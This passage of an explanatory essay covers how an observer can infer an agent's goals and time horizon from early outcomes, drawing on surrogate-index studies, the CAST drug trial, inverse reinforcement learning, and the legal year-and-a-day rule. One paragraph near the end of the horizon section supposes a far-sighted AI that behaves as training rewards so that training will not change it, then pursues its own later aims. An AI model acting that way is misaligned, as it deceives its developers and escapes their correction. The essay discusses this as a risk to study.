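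Comparability is easy to overlook. In the experiment, a coin flip decides who plants, so planting is unrelated to the love of sitting outdoors. In ordinary gardens the two still go together, so ponds with many larvae tend to belong to people who empty their buckets. The records therefore exaggerate the larvae's effect unless *X* includes the buckets.

Athey and colleagues show that these data alone can't test the assumptions, because neither data set contains both the action and the late outcome. But researchers can calculate how much a violation would matter. Suppose that among ponds with equally many larvae, flowers could still change the chance of a decline by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, say by feeding bats. If the other assumptions hold and half the ponds have flowers, Athey and colleagues' formula puts the true effect between 12.5 and 27.5 points. The possible error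 is less than 10 points because the records already reflect part of what the bats do.

### Tests against known results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on nine years of data from a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. They treated one site, Riverside, as the experiment and hid its late outcomes. They used three other sites as the records and hid who had been in the programme there. The real experiment in Riverside found that the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

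| Quarters of early data used | Early effect on employment, taken at face value | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The gains faded, so assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by almost a factor of two. The index came close after those six quarters. This is slightly less impressive than it looks, because they are a sixth of the nine years and account for about 2 of the 6.1 points. The forecast for the other thirty quarters was still good, contributing about 4.2 points when the true figure was 4.5.

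Because they had the hidden data, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of early results, they found no sign that the programme affected later employment except through those results. But people in Riverside had lower long-term employment than people elsewhere with the same early results, so comparability failed. The resulting error happened to be small. Without assuming comparability, the data would have been consistent with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points, and without assuming surrogacy, any effect from −18.6 to 12.4. Trusting the index therefore requires good reasons to believe its assumptions. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of early measurements that have matched late results in several studies. The gardener's observer would need a similar library for ponds, which could exist only if somebody had already waited many summers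 for the late results.

Businesses have tested the method too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with revenue over 18 months and found that, after the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of an average effect. Choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months had no detectable benefit. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined randomised comparisons at Netflix and concluded that the benefit of running more and shorter tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability. That trade is sensible for a company that runs hundreds of tests and can tolerate some mistakes, but it does little to help an observer who has to be right about one garden.

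Companies often use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. In Riverside, the right factor for six quarters would have been about 0.55, but nobody could have known that at the time without comparable long-term data.

### Hidden common causes

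Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause of both the early and late outcomes is enough to bias the estimate.

Suppose that larvae have no effect on mosquitoes. Half the ponds in the records are deep, but nobody recorded which. Deep ponds have many larvae 80% of the time and a decline in mosquitoes 80% of the time. For shallow ponds, both figures are 20%. Ponds with many larvae are mostly deep, so mosquitoes decline in 68% of them, compared with 32% of the others. If planting raises the share of ponds with many larvae by 50 points, as before, the index gives an effect of 0.5 × 36, or 18 points. This estimate is almost as large as the one in the earlier example, where the larvae worked, even though the true effect here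 is zero.

An action can improve the early result but worsen the late one. Researchers call this the surrogate paradox. An example in the 2024 paper is a change to an online service that increases people's use of it at first but makes them less likely to stay.

Its remedy relies on many past randomised experiments. Random assignment in those experiments changed the early outcome independently of the hidden cause, so researchers can compare how much each experiment changed the early outcome with how much it changed the late one. In the pond example, experiments that increased the number of larvae would have left the number of mosquitoes unchanged, so the false link would disappear.

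*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) instead uses proxies, measurements related to the hidden cause. An observer who didn't record a pond's depth might have recorded its temperature and the height of its reeds. Under some conditions, two suitable proxies contain enough information to correct for depth, even though neither measures it exactly.

*Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) sorts the available methods into four groups. The first two are surrogacy and proxies. The third, latent unconfoundedness, assumes that the early results fully reflect any hidden causes that influenced the action. The fourth, equi-confounding, assumes that hidden causes distort early and late comparisons by the same amount. For example, suppose planting seems to raise the share of ponds with many larvae by 60 points in ordinary gardens, but by only 50 in an experiment.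 Researchers would then subtract 10 points from the apparent effect on mosquitoes as well. The paper's own method estimates how late effects differ between kinds of cases. This is closer to what the gardener's observer wants than a single average, though it can't establish what happened in one garden.

These methods help when their assumptions are more believable than surrogacy. They don't remove the need for an assumption about something nobody measured.

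### Drugs that improved the early measurement

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a surrogate failing. After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. According to Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, the trial tested whether suppressing these beats would reduce deaths from disturbed heart rhythm. The entry criteria included a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra beats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

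The researchers first gave patients one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients whose drug did so entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. An observer who looked only at the early measurement would have called the treatment a success for all of them.

The researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

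Damaged heart muscle might cause both extra beats and deaths, in which case suppressing the beats wouldn't prevent the deaths. But a common cause alone can't explain why the drugs did harm. They almost certainly affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats didn't measure, although the mechanism was still unknown when the researchers analysed the deaths.

Adding more early measurements might not have helped. Non-fatal events such as fainting and new heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so an index that included them would probably have missed the danger too. The study continued with the third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports that researchers also stopped that part early, because of excess deaths from heart problems in the first two weeks and little prospect of a long-term benefit.

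### Gains that early evaluations missed

Early results can also hide a benefit. Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 families from poor neighbourhoods in five cities in an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. The department randomly offered some families vouchers to help pay rent in neighbourhoods where fewer than 10% of people were poor. Other families received ordinary vouchers or none.

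Early evaluations found better health among the adults who moved, but no significant effect on the earnings of adults or older children. An observer who inferred the programme's purpose from these results might have taken it for a health programme.

In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) returned to the experiment with tax records up to 2012, when more of the youngest children had grown up. Children under 13 whose families were offered the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than children in the group without vouchers. Only 48% of those families used the voucher, and the estimated gain for their children was $3,477, or 31%. For children aged 13 to 18 at the start, the offer had an estimated effect of -$967, which was not statistically significant.

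Chetty and colleagues then repeated their analysis with the restrictions of the earlier evaluations. The standard error in the last column measures chance variation, and an estimate needs to be roughly twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

| Children included | When researchers measured earnings | Effect of the offer on yearly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the start | At 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
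| All ages | At 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at the start | At 24 or older, 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Under 13 at the start | At ages 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

The third row shows about the same effect as the first, but in 2008 only 552 of the younger children were old enough to include, too few to distinguish the gain from chance. Waiting let the researchers include more children as well as collect later results.

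In the last row, earnings at 18 fail as a surrogate for earnings at 26 because the gain appeared only after the children had finished their education and started work. Someone who goes to college may earn less at 19 because of it. College attendance would have been a better early sign, since the voucher offer raised it by 2.5 percentage points, from 16.5%, between the ages of 18 and 20. But a typical child in the group was eight at the start, so even that sign would have taken about ten years to appear. The earlier evaluation had found no significant effect on the younger movers' education while they were adolescents.

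The gain for younger children is probably real, and not the result of searching through many groups until one showed a gain. Chetty and colleagues had predicted beforehand that younger children would gain more, based on a separate study of families who moved. They also reshuffled the voucher offers at random 5,000 times, and fewer than 1% of the reshuffled data sets contained a subgroup with results as strong across five outcomes. It is less certain that each extra year in a better neighbourhood produced the gain, because nobody randomly assigned the age at which children moved.

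### Early results as evidence of an aim

An observer trying to identify the gardener's goal faces a similar problem with time. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. The observer could calculate it for next summer's mosquitoes, for mosquitoes in ten years, or for any later outcome, with no obvious place to stop.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the observer can often stop early. Let *D* be the agent's decisions, *T* a late outcome and *S* a set of variables that the observer can record sooner. If *S* blocks every path between *D* and *T*, then

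MEG for *T* ≤ MEG for *S*

where each side is the highest score over all utility functions that depend only on the variable named. Behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the outcome. They conclude that an observer need not look "arbitrarily far into the future", because an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow.

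A driver who wants to arrive safely goes fast on a dry road and slowly on ice, so no preference about speed alone accurately predicts how she drives. Ice affects both her decision and her safety, so speed doesn't block every path between them. If the observer records ice as well as speed, the theorem applies.

The proof takes any utility function for the late outcome and builds one for the intermediate variables:

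*U_S*(*s*) = Σ P(*T* = *t* | *S* = *s*) × *U_T*(*t*), summing over the values *t* of *T*.

Because *S* blocks every path, P(*T* = *t* | *S* = *s*) is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same average utility under *U_S* as under *U_T*, so for any goal in *T* there is a goal in *S* that leads to the same predictions about behaviour.

The formula for *U_S* has the same form as the surrogate index. If a decline in mosquitoes is worth 1 to the gardener and anything else is worth 0, then an autumn with many larvae is worth 0.7 to her and an autumn with few is worth 0.3. These are the figures from the pond records. A researcher who uses the index to predict mosquitoes should put the same values on larvae as a gardener who cares only about mosquitoes.

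As an example of the theorem, suppose the gardener matches her plant to the soil in 80% of springs, and soil affects mosquitoes only through the plants. The pond gets many larvae 75% of the time with the matching plant and 25% of the time with the wrong one, so the chance that mosquitoes decline is 60% with the matching plant and 40% with the wrong one. The best prediction uses β = 2.8 if the goal is larvae and β = 6.9 if it is fewer mosquitoes. In both cases, the predicted chance that she chooses the matching plant is 80%, so both goals score 0.19 and an observer who leaves in autumn loses no evidence.

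The observer needs less information for this than for predicting the effect. Predicting the effect with the surrogate index requires records of how often mosquitoes decline after autumns with many larvae. The theorem requires only that the larvae and whatever else the observer records block every path, so it covers late outcomes the observer has never measured.

### Where the theorem stops

The inequality holds in only one direction. Suppose the gardener can choose each spring between a plant that attracts red dragonflies and one that attracts blue ones, and she always picks the red. Both kinds eat equally many mosquitoes. If the observer records the species of larvae, her behaviour is maximally goal-directed towards the species, but it provides no evidence that she aims to reduce mosquitoes.

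The opposite can happen if the observer misses a path. Suppose she chooses between two plants that produce the same larvae, but one of them also feeds moths, which keep a colony of bats nearby. If she always picks the plant that feeds the moths, an observer who records only larvae will see no sign of a goal.

| Her choice each spring | MEG for the larvae recorded | MEG for next summer's mosquitoes |
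|---|---|---|
| She matches the plant to the soil 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| She always picks the plant for red dragonflies | 0.69 | 0 |
| She always picks the plant that feeds the bats' moths | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row is consistent with the theorem, because larvae alone don't block the path through the bats. But it shows that the remark about next week and tomorrow depends heavily on a full record of tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues' simulated worlds have such a record, because the current state includes everything that can affect later steps. In a real garden, the state in autumn includes the bats, the emptied buckets and any contract she has signed for work in May, so an observer who counted only pond life would miss a plan written in that contract.

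CAST shows another way the two uses of early results can differ. Doctors who prescribed those drugs before the trial were presumably trying to save lives, and their choice of drugs that suppressed extra beats was good evidence of this. But the extra beats were a very poor guide to whether patients would live. An observer needs to know the real causal paths to predict an effect, but identifying an aim requires the paths the agent believes in. Because MEG uses the real paths and doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it, it could count the prescriptions as evidence that the doctors wanted patients to die.

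An observer in autumn can learn from a low score if the gardener understands her pond. Choices that show no pattern with respect to the larvae, or to anything else that could carry an effect forward, give no evidence that she is aiming at mosquitoes next summer or at any later result of her planting. A high score for larvae is compatible with several goals. She may want fewer mosquitoes, hope that a pleasanter garden will help her sell the house in three years, or simply like dragonflies.

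## Telling a short-term aim from a long-term one

A gardener who plants for colour this summer and one who plants to keep mosquitoes away next summer may buy the same flowers and put them in the same place. They differ in their horizon, which is how far ahead an agent considers outcomes. An observer who leaves in autumn has to judge the horizon from what the gardener does before then, and many of those actions would be the same with either horizon.

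### Choices that fit both aims

Suppose a shop sells three seed mixes. Each would give the gardener some enjoyment this summer, while the observer is there, and some next summer, after the observer has left. Mix C has plain flowers that bring in the dragonflies.

| Seed mix | Enjoyment this summer | Enjoyment next summer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 20 |

Let *w* be the weight she gives to next summer's enjoyment compared with this summer's. *w* is 0 if she cares only about this summer and 1 if she cares about both equally. Mix A is then worth 6 + 6*w* to her, B is worth 4 + 3*w*, and C is worth 4 + 20*w*.

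If the shop has only A and B, she will choose A whatever her horizon, because it is better in both summers. The observer could watch her do this for twenty springs and learn nothing about *w*. If the shop has A and C, she will choose C when 4 + 20*w* is more than 6 + 6*w*, or when *w* is more than one seventh. The observer can then learn only whether *w* is above or below one seventh. Someone who gives next summer a fifth of the weight of this one will choose C, and so will someone who gives both summers equal weight.

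An observer who scores only this summer sees her take 4 when she could have had 6, and will call the choice a mistake. If she chooses this way every spring, the observer will think she keeps repeating the mistake. Her MEG for this summer's enjoyment would still reach its maximum, because MEG treats consistently avoiding something as goal-directed too. A more charitable observer, who assumes that she knows what she is doing, would have to conclude, wrongly, that she prefers plain flowers to showy ones, because that goal fits everything she did.

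### Assuming the wrong discount rate

Computer scientists have worked out how badly this kind of error can affect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Most versions of the method assume that the agent discounts exponentially, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a low γ amounts to a short horizon. If γ is 0.9 per year, a reward of 10 in two years is worth 8.1 today.

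Even an observer who knows γ can't fully recover the rewards. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour leaves them open to a change known as potential shaping. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in situation *s*′. Choose any number Φ for each situation, and set

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

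This is like lending the agent money when it arrives in a situation and collecting the debt, with interest, when it leaves. The loan and the repayment cancel out, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

Suppose the gardener's reward is −3 for the effort of planting and 4 for the enjoyment it brings next summer, and her γ is 0.9. Planting is worth −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0, so she tends to plant. At best, an observer can learn from her choices that planting is worth 0.6 more to her than doing nothing, and many pairs of rewards give this difference.

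| Rewards | For planting | Next summer | Worth of planting at the observer's γ | Worth of planting at her real γ of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her real ones | −3 | 4 | | 0.6 |
| A pair that fits if the observer assumes γ = 0.9 | 9.6 | −10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A pair that fits if the observer assumes γ = 0.8 | 8.6 | −10 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| A pair that fits if the observer assumes γ = 0.89 | 89.6 | −100 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

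The pair for γ = 0.9 already gets her feelings about next summer backwards, but this doesn't affect predictions about whether she will plant. The pairs for 0.8 and 0.89 are worse, because someone with those rewards and her real patience would not plant at all. The observer has inferred a goal that favours the opposite of what she did. In the last row, the observer's γ is off by only 0.01. A smaller error in γ requires larger numbers to cause the same mistake, but any error can cause it if the numbers are large enough.

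Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use an example of this kind to explain a general theorem. It needs three definitions:

- A behavioural model *f*_γ takes a reward function and gives the policy of an agent that has those rewards and discounts at γ.
- The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Around 0.5, the two rankings have roughly nothing to do with each other.
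- One model is ε-robust to misspecification with another if an observer who assumes the one, when the agent really follows the other, can only infer reward functions within ε of the true one. (The full definition adds some technical conditions.)

The theorem concerns models in which potential shaping with discount rate γ never changes the policy that *f*_γ gives. For any such model, if γ₁ and γ₂ differ at all, *f*_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with *f*_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5. This is true in every environment where at least one choice affects what happens next, whatever discount rate is used to measure the distance.

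The condition on *f*_γ covers agents that always choose the best option and the usual models of agents that make random errors. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) had supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct conclusions. The theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

The result is about the worst case, though. Few observers would believe that a gardener values an afternoon's digging at 89.6 and the following summer at −100. Someone who can rule out such rewards on other grounds may do quite well with a slightly wrong γ. The 2022 paper also describes an extreme case in which a wrong γ does no harm, because only one step ever carries a reward and γ has no effect on which policies are best. The theorem does establish that such inferences depend heavily on the observer's background beliefs about what people want, and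 that the behaviour can't correct those beliefs.

Exponential discounting is also a doubtful assumption about people, who seem to fit hyperbolic discounting better. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), for some number *k*. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows for any pattern of discounting, including a hard cut-off after which nothing counts. It shows that an observer who knows exactly how an agent discounts, and has unlimited data on it, can still fail to predict an agent with the same rewards but different discounting. This can happen in nearly any environment if the two agents weigh the next step differently against the present, and in some environments even if they differ only about later steps. With a hard cut-off, for example, if a gardener never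 looks beyond September, an observer can't learn from her choices how she would feel about the following July.

### Estimating the horizon

The observer could try to infer the agent's horizon along with its goal, instead of assuming the horizon. Economists have wanted to do this for decades, because predictions about how people will respond to a new policy often depend on how patient they are. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, explain that the frequencies of people's choices can't by themselves identify the discount factor, so most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99.

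The seed mixes give a simple version of the difficulty. If the observer halves everyone's figures for next summer and doubles *w*, every mix keeps the same value. The observer therefore can't tell from any choice among the mixes whether a gardener expects 20 from mix C and gives it half weight, or expects 10 and gives it full weight.

Hao and colleagues show that modest assumptions about payoffs can narrow the range of possible discount rates. They studied crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. What a farmer grows this year affects next year's harvest, so these choices are some evidence of how patient the farmer is. In one group of fields, corn followed corn about 40% of the time. Assuming only that farmers' payoffs rise with a crop's market profitability, the researchers estimated that the discount rate for this group was between 0.681 and 0.848. If that is right, these farmers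 were less patient than most studies assume. But a farmer who expected to lose the lease would also give next year's harvest less weight, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the farmer is short-sighted by temperament.

Another obstacle is that the discount factor that best predicts an agent's choices may not be the agent's own. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) inferred rewards and discount factors together in four kinds of simulated grid world, where the expert's real discount factor (γ) was 0.99. For each of 20 lower values, their program learned rewards from 80% of the expert's recorded choices, then checked how well those rewards predicted the other 20%. In all four kinds of world, some value below 0.99 led to fewer wrong predictions than 0.99 itself.

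A far-sighted agent could reasonably behave in many more ways than a short-sighted one, so an observer who assumes a long horizon has more ways to fit a few observations by accident. Assuming a short horizon introduces some error, because the agent does look further ahead, but with little data this error can be smaller than the error from overfitting.

An observer who has few observations and picks the horizon that predicts best will tend to judge far-sighted agents to be short-sighted. This is a difficulty for the view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour. A defender could reply that the agent's goal is given by the hypothesis that would predict best with unlimited data. That reply seems reasonable, but someone who watches one gardener for one summer doesn't have unlimited data.

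### Observations that separate the two aims

The most direct evidence is a choice in which the two aims conflict, such as A against C. The observer can estimate *w* more exactly by repeating the choice with different late payoffs and the same payoff this summer. When mix C gives 4 this summer and *c* next summer, the gardener prefers it to A if *c* is more than 6 + 2/*w*. If she starts buying C once *c* passes 10, her *w* is one half. If she never buys C, however large *c* is, next summer probably plays no part in her choice.

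New information can also reveal a long-term aim. Suppose she expected only 3 from mix C next summer until the observer told her that dragonflies eat mosquitoes. Nothing about this summer has changed, so if she believes the observer and switches to C, next summer must matter to her.

Economists have often relied on this kind of evidence, for example when regulations change households' future expenses but not their present ones. But Abbring and Daljord (2018) proved in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that a single change of this sort generally narrows the discount rate only to a limited set of values, which may contain more than one. Suppose a change to one of the mixes would give the gardener an extra 10 next year and take away 12.5 the year after. If her γ is 0.2, the change is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to her. If her γ is 0.6, it is worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. An impatient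 gardener cares little about either year, while a more patient one cares about both but finds that they nearly cancel, so the two respond identically.

A further change would usually distinguish them. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that at least two changes are necessary if people give the present extra weight on top of ordinary discounting, since the observer then has two unknown numbers to work out. Watching the agent in different environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments differ enough, the inferred rewards will carry over to new environments while remaining partly undetermined.

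An agent's plans can help identify its long-term aims when its choices don't match them. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the later benefits 30. She discounts hyperbolically, giving weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to successive steps, starting with the current one. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she wants to join and exercise. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

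Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this change of mind. If she is resolute, she joins and exercises anyway. If she is naive, she joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go home and doesn't join. The rewards and the discounting are the same in all three cases, but an observer who saw only her behaviour might conclude that the naive woman wanted a membership card and that the sophisticated one had no interest in fitness.

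The naive woman's diary, with three sessions a week marked in it, would be better evidence of her aim when she joined. The sophisticated woman has no such plan, but she should welcome a way to commit herself to exercising. If the gym offered a contract with a fine of 2 for not turning up, she would join and exercise, because exercising (−1) would be better than going home (−2). Someone with no interest in the later benefits would turn the contract down.

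### Whether looking far ahead is part of having a goal

Researchers who study the risks of AI disagree about whether looking further ahead makes an agent more goal-directed. In a literature review, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman listed far-sightedness as one of five properties that writers associate with goal-directed systems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post that applies the list to the inner workings of such systems, leaves far-sightedness out. It argues that far-sighted agents are more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, and that the internal difference between the two could be "as small as a single discount parameter".

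Replying to the post, one reviewer wrote that far-sightedness seemed to be more a property of a system's internal structure than of its behaviour. A system with an internally represented goal should therefore show some far-sightedness. The reviewer added that the review had not claimed all five properties were necessary.

The post seems right that a short horizon doesn't make an agent less goal-directed. A gardener who cares only about this summer, and always picks the best mix for it, is pursuing something as consistently as anyone could. Rats that press a lever for immediate food pass the devaluation test. But short-sighted and far-sighted agents differ by more than a single parameter. Raising *w* from 0 to 1 would not lead a gardener to choose mix C if she had never heard of the dragonflies. A far-sighted agent also needs beliefs about distant effects, and often the ability to follow a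 plan until they occur. There is presumably a minimum horizon too, since an agent that took no account of anything after its own movements could hardly be aiming at an outcome. Above that minimum, a longer horizon changes which goals an agent can have more than how strongly it pursues them.

Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, and whether a mouse would go for cheese that it could eat only later. If it would, eating at once was not essential to its goal. If it wouldn't, the observer can say either that it wants cheese but gives tomorrow no weight, or that it wants only today's cheese. These descriptions predict the same choices, for the same reason that halving next summer's figures and doubling *w* made no difference, so choosing between them is a matter of convention. For most purposes, the observer wants to know whether tomorrow's cheese influences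 the mouse at all, which doesn't depend on that choice.

Horizons matter in AI safety because developers often train a system by scoring what it achieves within an episode, a limited period of activity. The system might come to care about what happens afterwards, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls having beyond-episode goals. As with the observer who scores only this summer, the later effects don't count towards the score. In choices like A against B, a far-sighted system earns the same score as a short-sighted one, so training favors neither. In choices like A against C, a system that picked C would score lower, and training would tend to make it pick A in future. But a far-sighted system that understood this might pick A from the start to stop training from changing it, then pursue the later payoffs after training ended. In that case, its choice of A would also fit both aims.

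### When nothing separates them

Suppose the shop never stocks mix C. The gardener buys A rather than B every spring until she dies and never tells anyone why. Nobody can then find out whether next summer's enjoyment was part of her aim.

Her choices reliably led to more enjoyment in both summers. If a goal is a pattern in results, we have no reason to count enjoyment in one summer as her goal and leave out the other.

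If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, the two aims are tied, because both predict everything she did equally well. Dennett accepts that in a tie there may be no fact about which aim is hers. But the aims differ in what they predict she would have done if the shop had stocked mix C, so whether this view gives an answer depends on whether predictions about choices she was never offered count.

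If a goal is what the agent would adjust to, there is a definite answer to whether the gardener's aim was short-term or long-term, but nobody will learn it. If mix A had stopped flowering after one summer, she would have switched to B as long as the weight she gave next summer, *w*, was more than two thirds of the weight she gave this one, because B's total of 4 + 3*w* would then have been more than A's 6. If she had no interest in next summer, she would have kept buying A.

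If a goal is the agent's reason for acting, her goal depends on what she had in mind at the shop, which may not include everything that would have changed her choice. She may have thought only of this summer's colour each time she bought the seeds, yet have switched at once if the shopkeeper had said the flowers would not come back. In that case she cared about next summer, but that was not why she bought mix A.

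## Whether a late outcome changes what the agent did

If the gardener's flowers reduce next summer's mosquitoes, people can then truthfully say that she reduced them, which they couldn't in autumn. Yet she may have done nothing more in the meantime. Philosophers usually discuss this puzzle with the example of a man who shoots someone on Monday, and the victim dies of the wound on Friday. It is hard to say when the gunman killed him.

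### When a killing happens

A gunman shoots a man on Monday, and the man dies on Friday. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed the puzzle of when such a killing happens in *The Time of a Killing* (1971). On Davidson's view of action, the killing happened on Monday, because all the gunman did to kill the man was pull the trigger. But then he killed the man four days before the man died. A second answer, which *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* traces to Thomson, is that the killing lasted from Monday to Friday. This avoids the first problem, but it implies that if the police shot the gunman dead on Tuesday, he would still be killing the man on Wednesday.

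Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, defends an answer that Thomson had called fanciful. He argues that the gunman performed one action, on Monday, and that it became a killing on Friday. Bennett points out that actions often gain properties after they are over. When a woman gave birth to Richard Wagner in 1813, for example, that event became the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* only when he composed the opera nearly seventy years later, although nothing about the birth itself had changed. Bennett calls these properties delayed characteristics, in contrast to the immediate ones an action has when it occurs.

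*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* compares killing to baking a cake. Once the cake is in the oven, the baker has nothing left to do, but the baking goes on. In the same way, the killing continues until Friday, although the gunman's part in it ends on Monday.

| Answer | What is true on Wednesday, while the victim is alive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The killing is the shooting. | The killing is over. | The gunman has killed a man who is still alive. |
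| The gunman's act of killing lasts until the death. | The gunman is still killing him. | The gunman may already be dead. |
| The shooting becomes a killing when the victim dies. | The shooting is over and is not yet a killing. | It is strained English to say that an action "became a killing". |
| The killing is a process that outlasts the gunman's part in it. | The killing is under way, and the gunman has finished his part. | It treats processes as a separate kind of thing from events, which many philosophers reject. |

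These answers disagree about how to describe the shooting, but none of them implies that Friday's death changes what the gunman wanted or believed on Monday. Bennett's is probably the most useful to an observer because it separates the parts of a description that become true at different times. If the gardener planted in order to reduce mosquitoes, she already had that goal in April. It becomes true only the following summer that her planting reduced them, so an observer who leaves in autumn can know why she planted but not whether it worked.

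The process view is no guide to the gardener's aim. If planting starts a process that ends in fewer mosquitoes, one could say in autumn that she is reducing them, but this would be equally true of a gardener who planted for colour and had never heard of dragonflies.

### The year-and-a-day rule

Bennett notes that the law treats a late death much as he does. Prosecutors may charge the gunman with assault on Monday and change the charge to homicide when the victim dies. For centuries, however, English law limited how late this change could come.

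The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* abolished a rule under which courts "conclusively presumed" that an act had not caused a death if the victim died more than a year and a day later. No evidence could show otherwise, and the evaluation window was the same length whatever the injury.

The rule seems to have begun as a time limit on private prosecutions. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong, in *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997), traces it to a statute of 1278 that gave a victim's relatives a year and a day to begin one. By 1557, a legal textbook was applying the period to the death itself. The historian William Holdsworth thought that courts had at first presumed a connection between the injury and the death if the victim died within the period. If he was right, a rule that had helped to prove causation later prevented anyone from proving it when the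 victim died after the period ended.

The usual justification was that medieval medicine could not establish what had caused a death so long after an injury. Suppose, for example, that 4% of people die of other causes each year, and that a certain kind of wound kills 20% of its victims in the first week. If a wounded person dies in that week, the odds are about 260 to 1 that the wound was responsible. If the wound also kills 0.5% of the remaining victims in the thirteenth month, the odds for a death in that month are only 1.5 to 1, far too weak for a murder conviction.

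Medical advances weakened the case for the rule, partly by providing better evidence. If an autopsy finds damage that is present in 95% of deaths from such wounds and 1% of other deaths, the odds that the wound caused a death in the thirteenth month rise from 1.5 to 1 to more than 140 to 1. Doctors could also keep badly injured people alive for much longer, so more deaths fell outside the limit. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1996), Lord Dormand described the case of Michael Gibson, who was attacked in April 1992 and died in August 1993 after 16 months in a coma. His attacker served a sentence for grievous bodily harm and left prison two months after Gibson died.

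A 1908 case shows how artificial the presumption could be. A father injured his baby in November 1906 and again in December 1907, and the child died in March 1908. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of manslaughter even if the earlier injuries alone had caused the death. The appeal court disagreed, holding that a death more than a year and a day after an injury must be due to some other cause. The court based this on the dates alone and needed no medical evidence of another cause.

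Defenders of the rule argued that nobody should remain at risk of a murder charge indefinitely. This is a reasonable concern about when to prosecute, but it has no bearing on what caused the death. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong took up a remark by the legal scholar D. E. C. Yale that the rule was really a time limit "masquerading" as a rule about causation.

The 1996 Act abolished the year-and-a-day rule in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for acts committed from then on, so courts there now decide from the evidence what caused a late death. But prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent if the victim died more than three years after the injury, or if the defendant already has a conviction connected with the death.

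### Two late deaths in the United States

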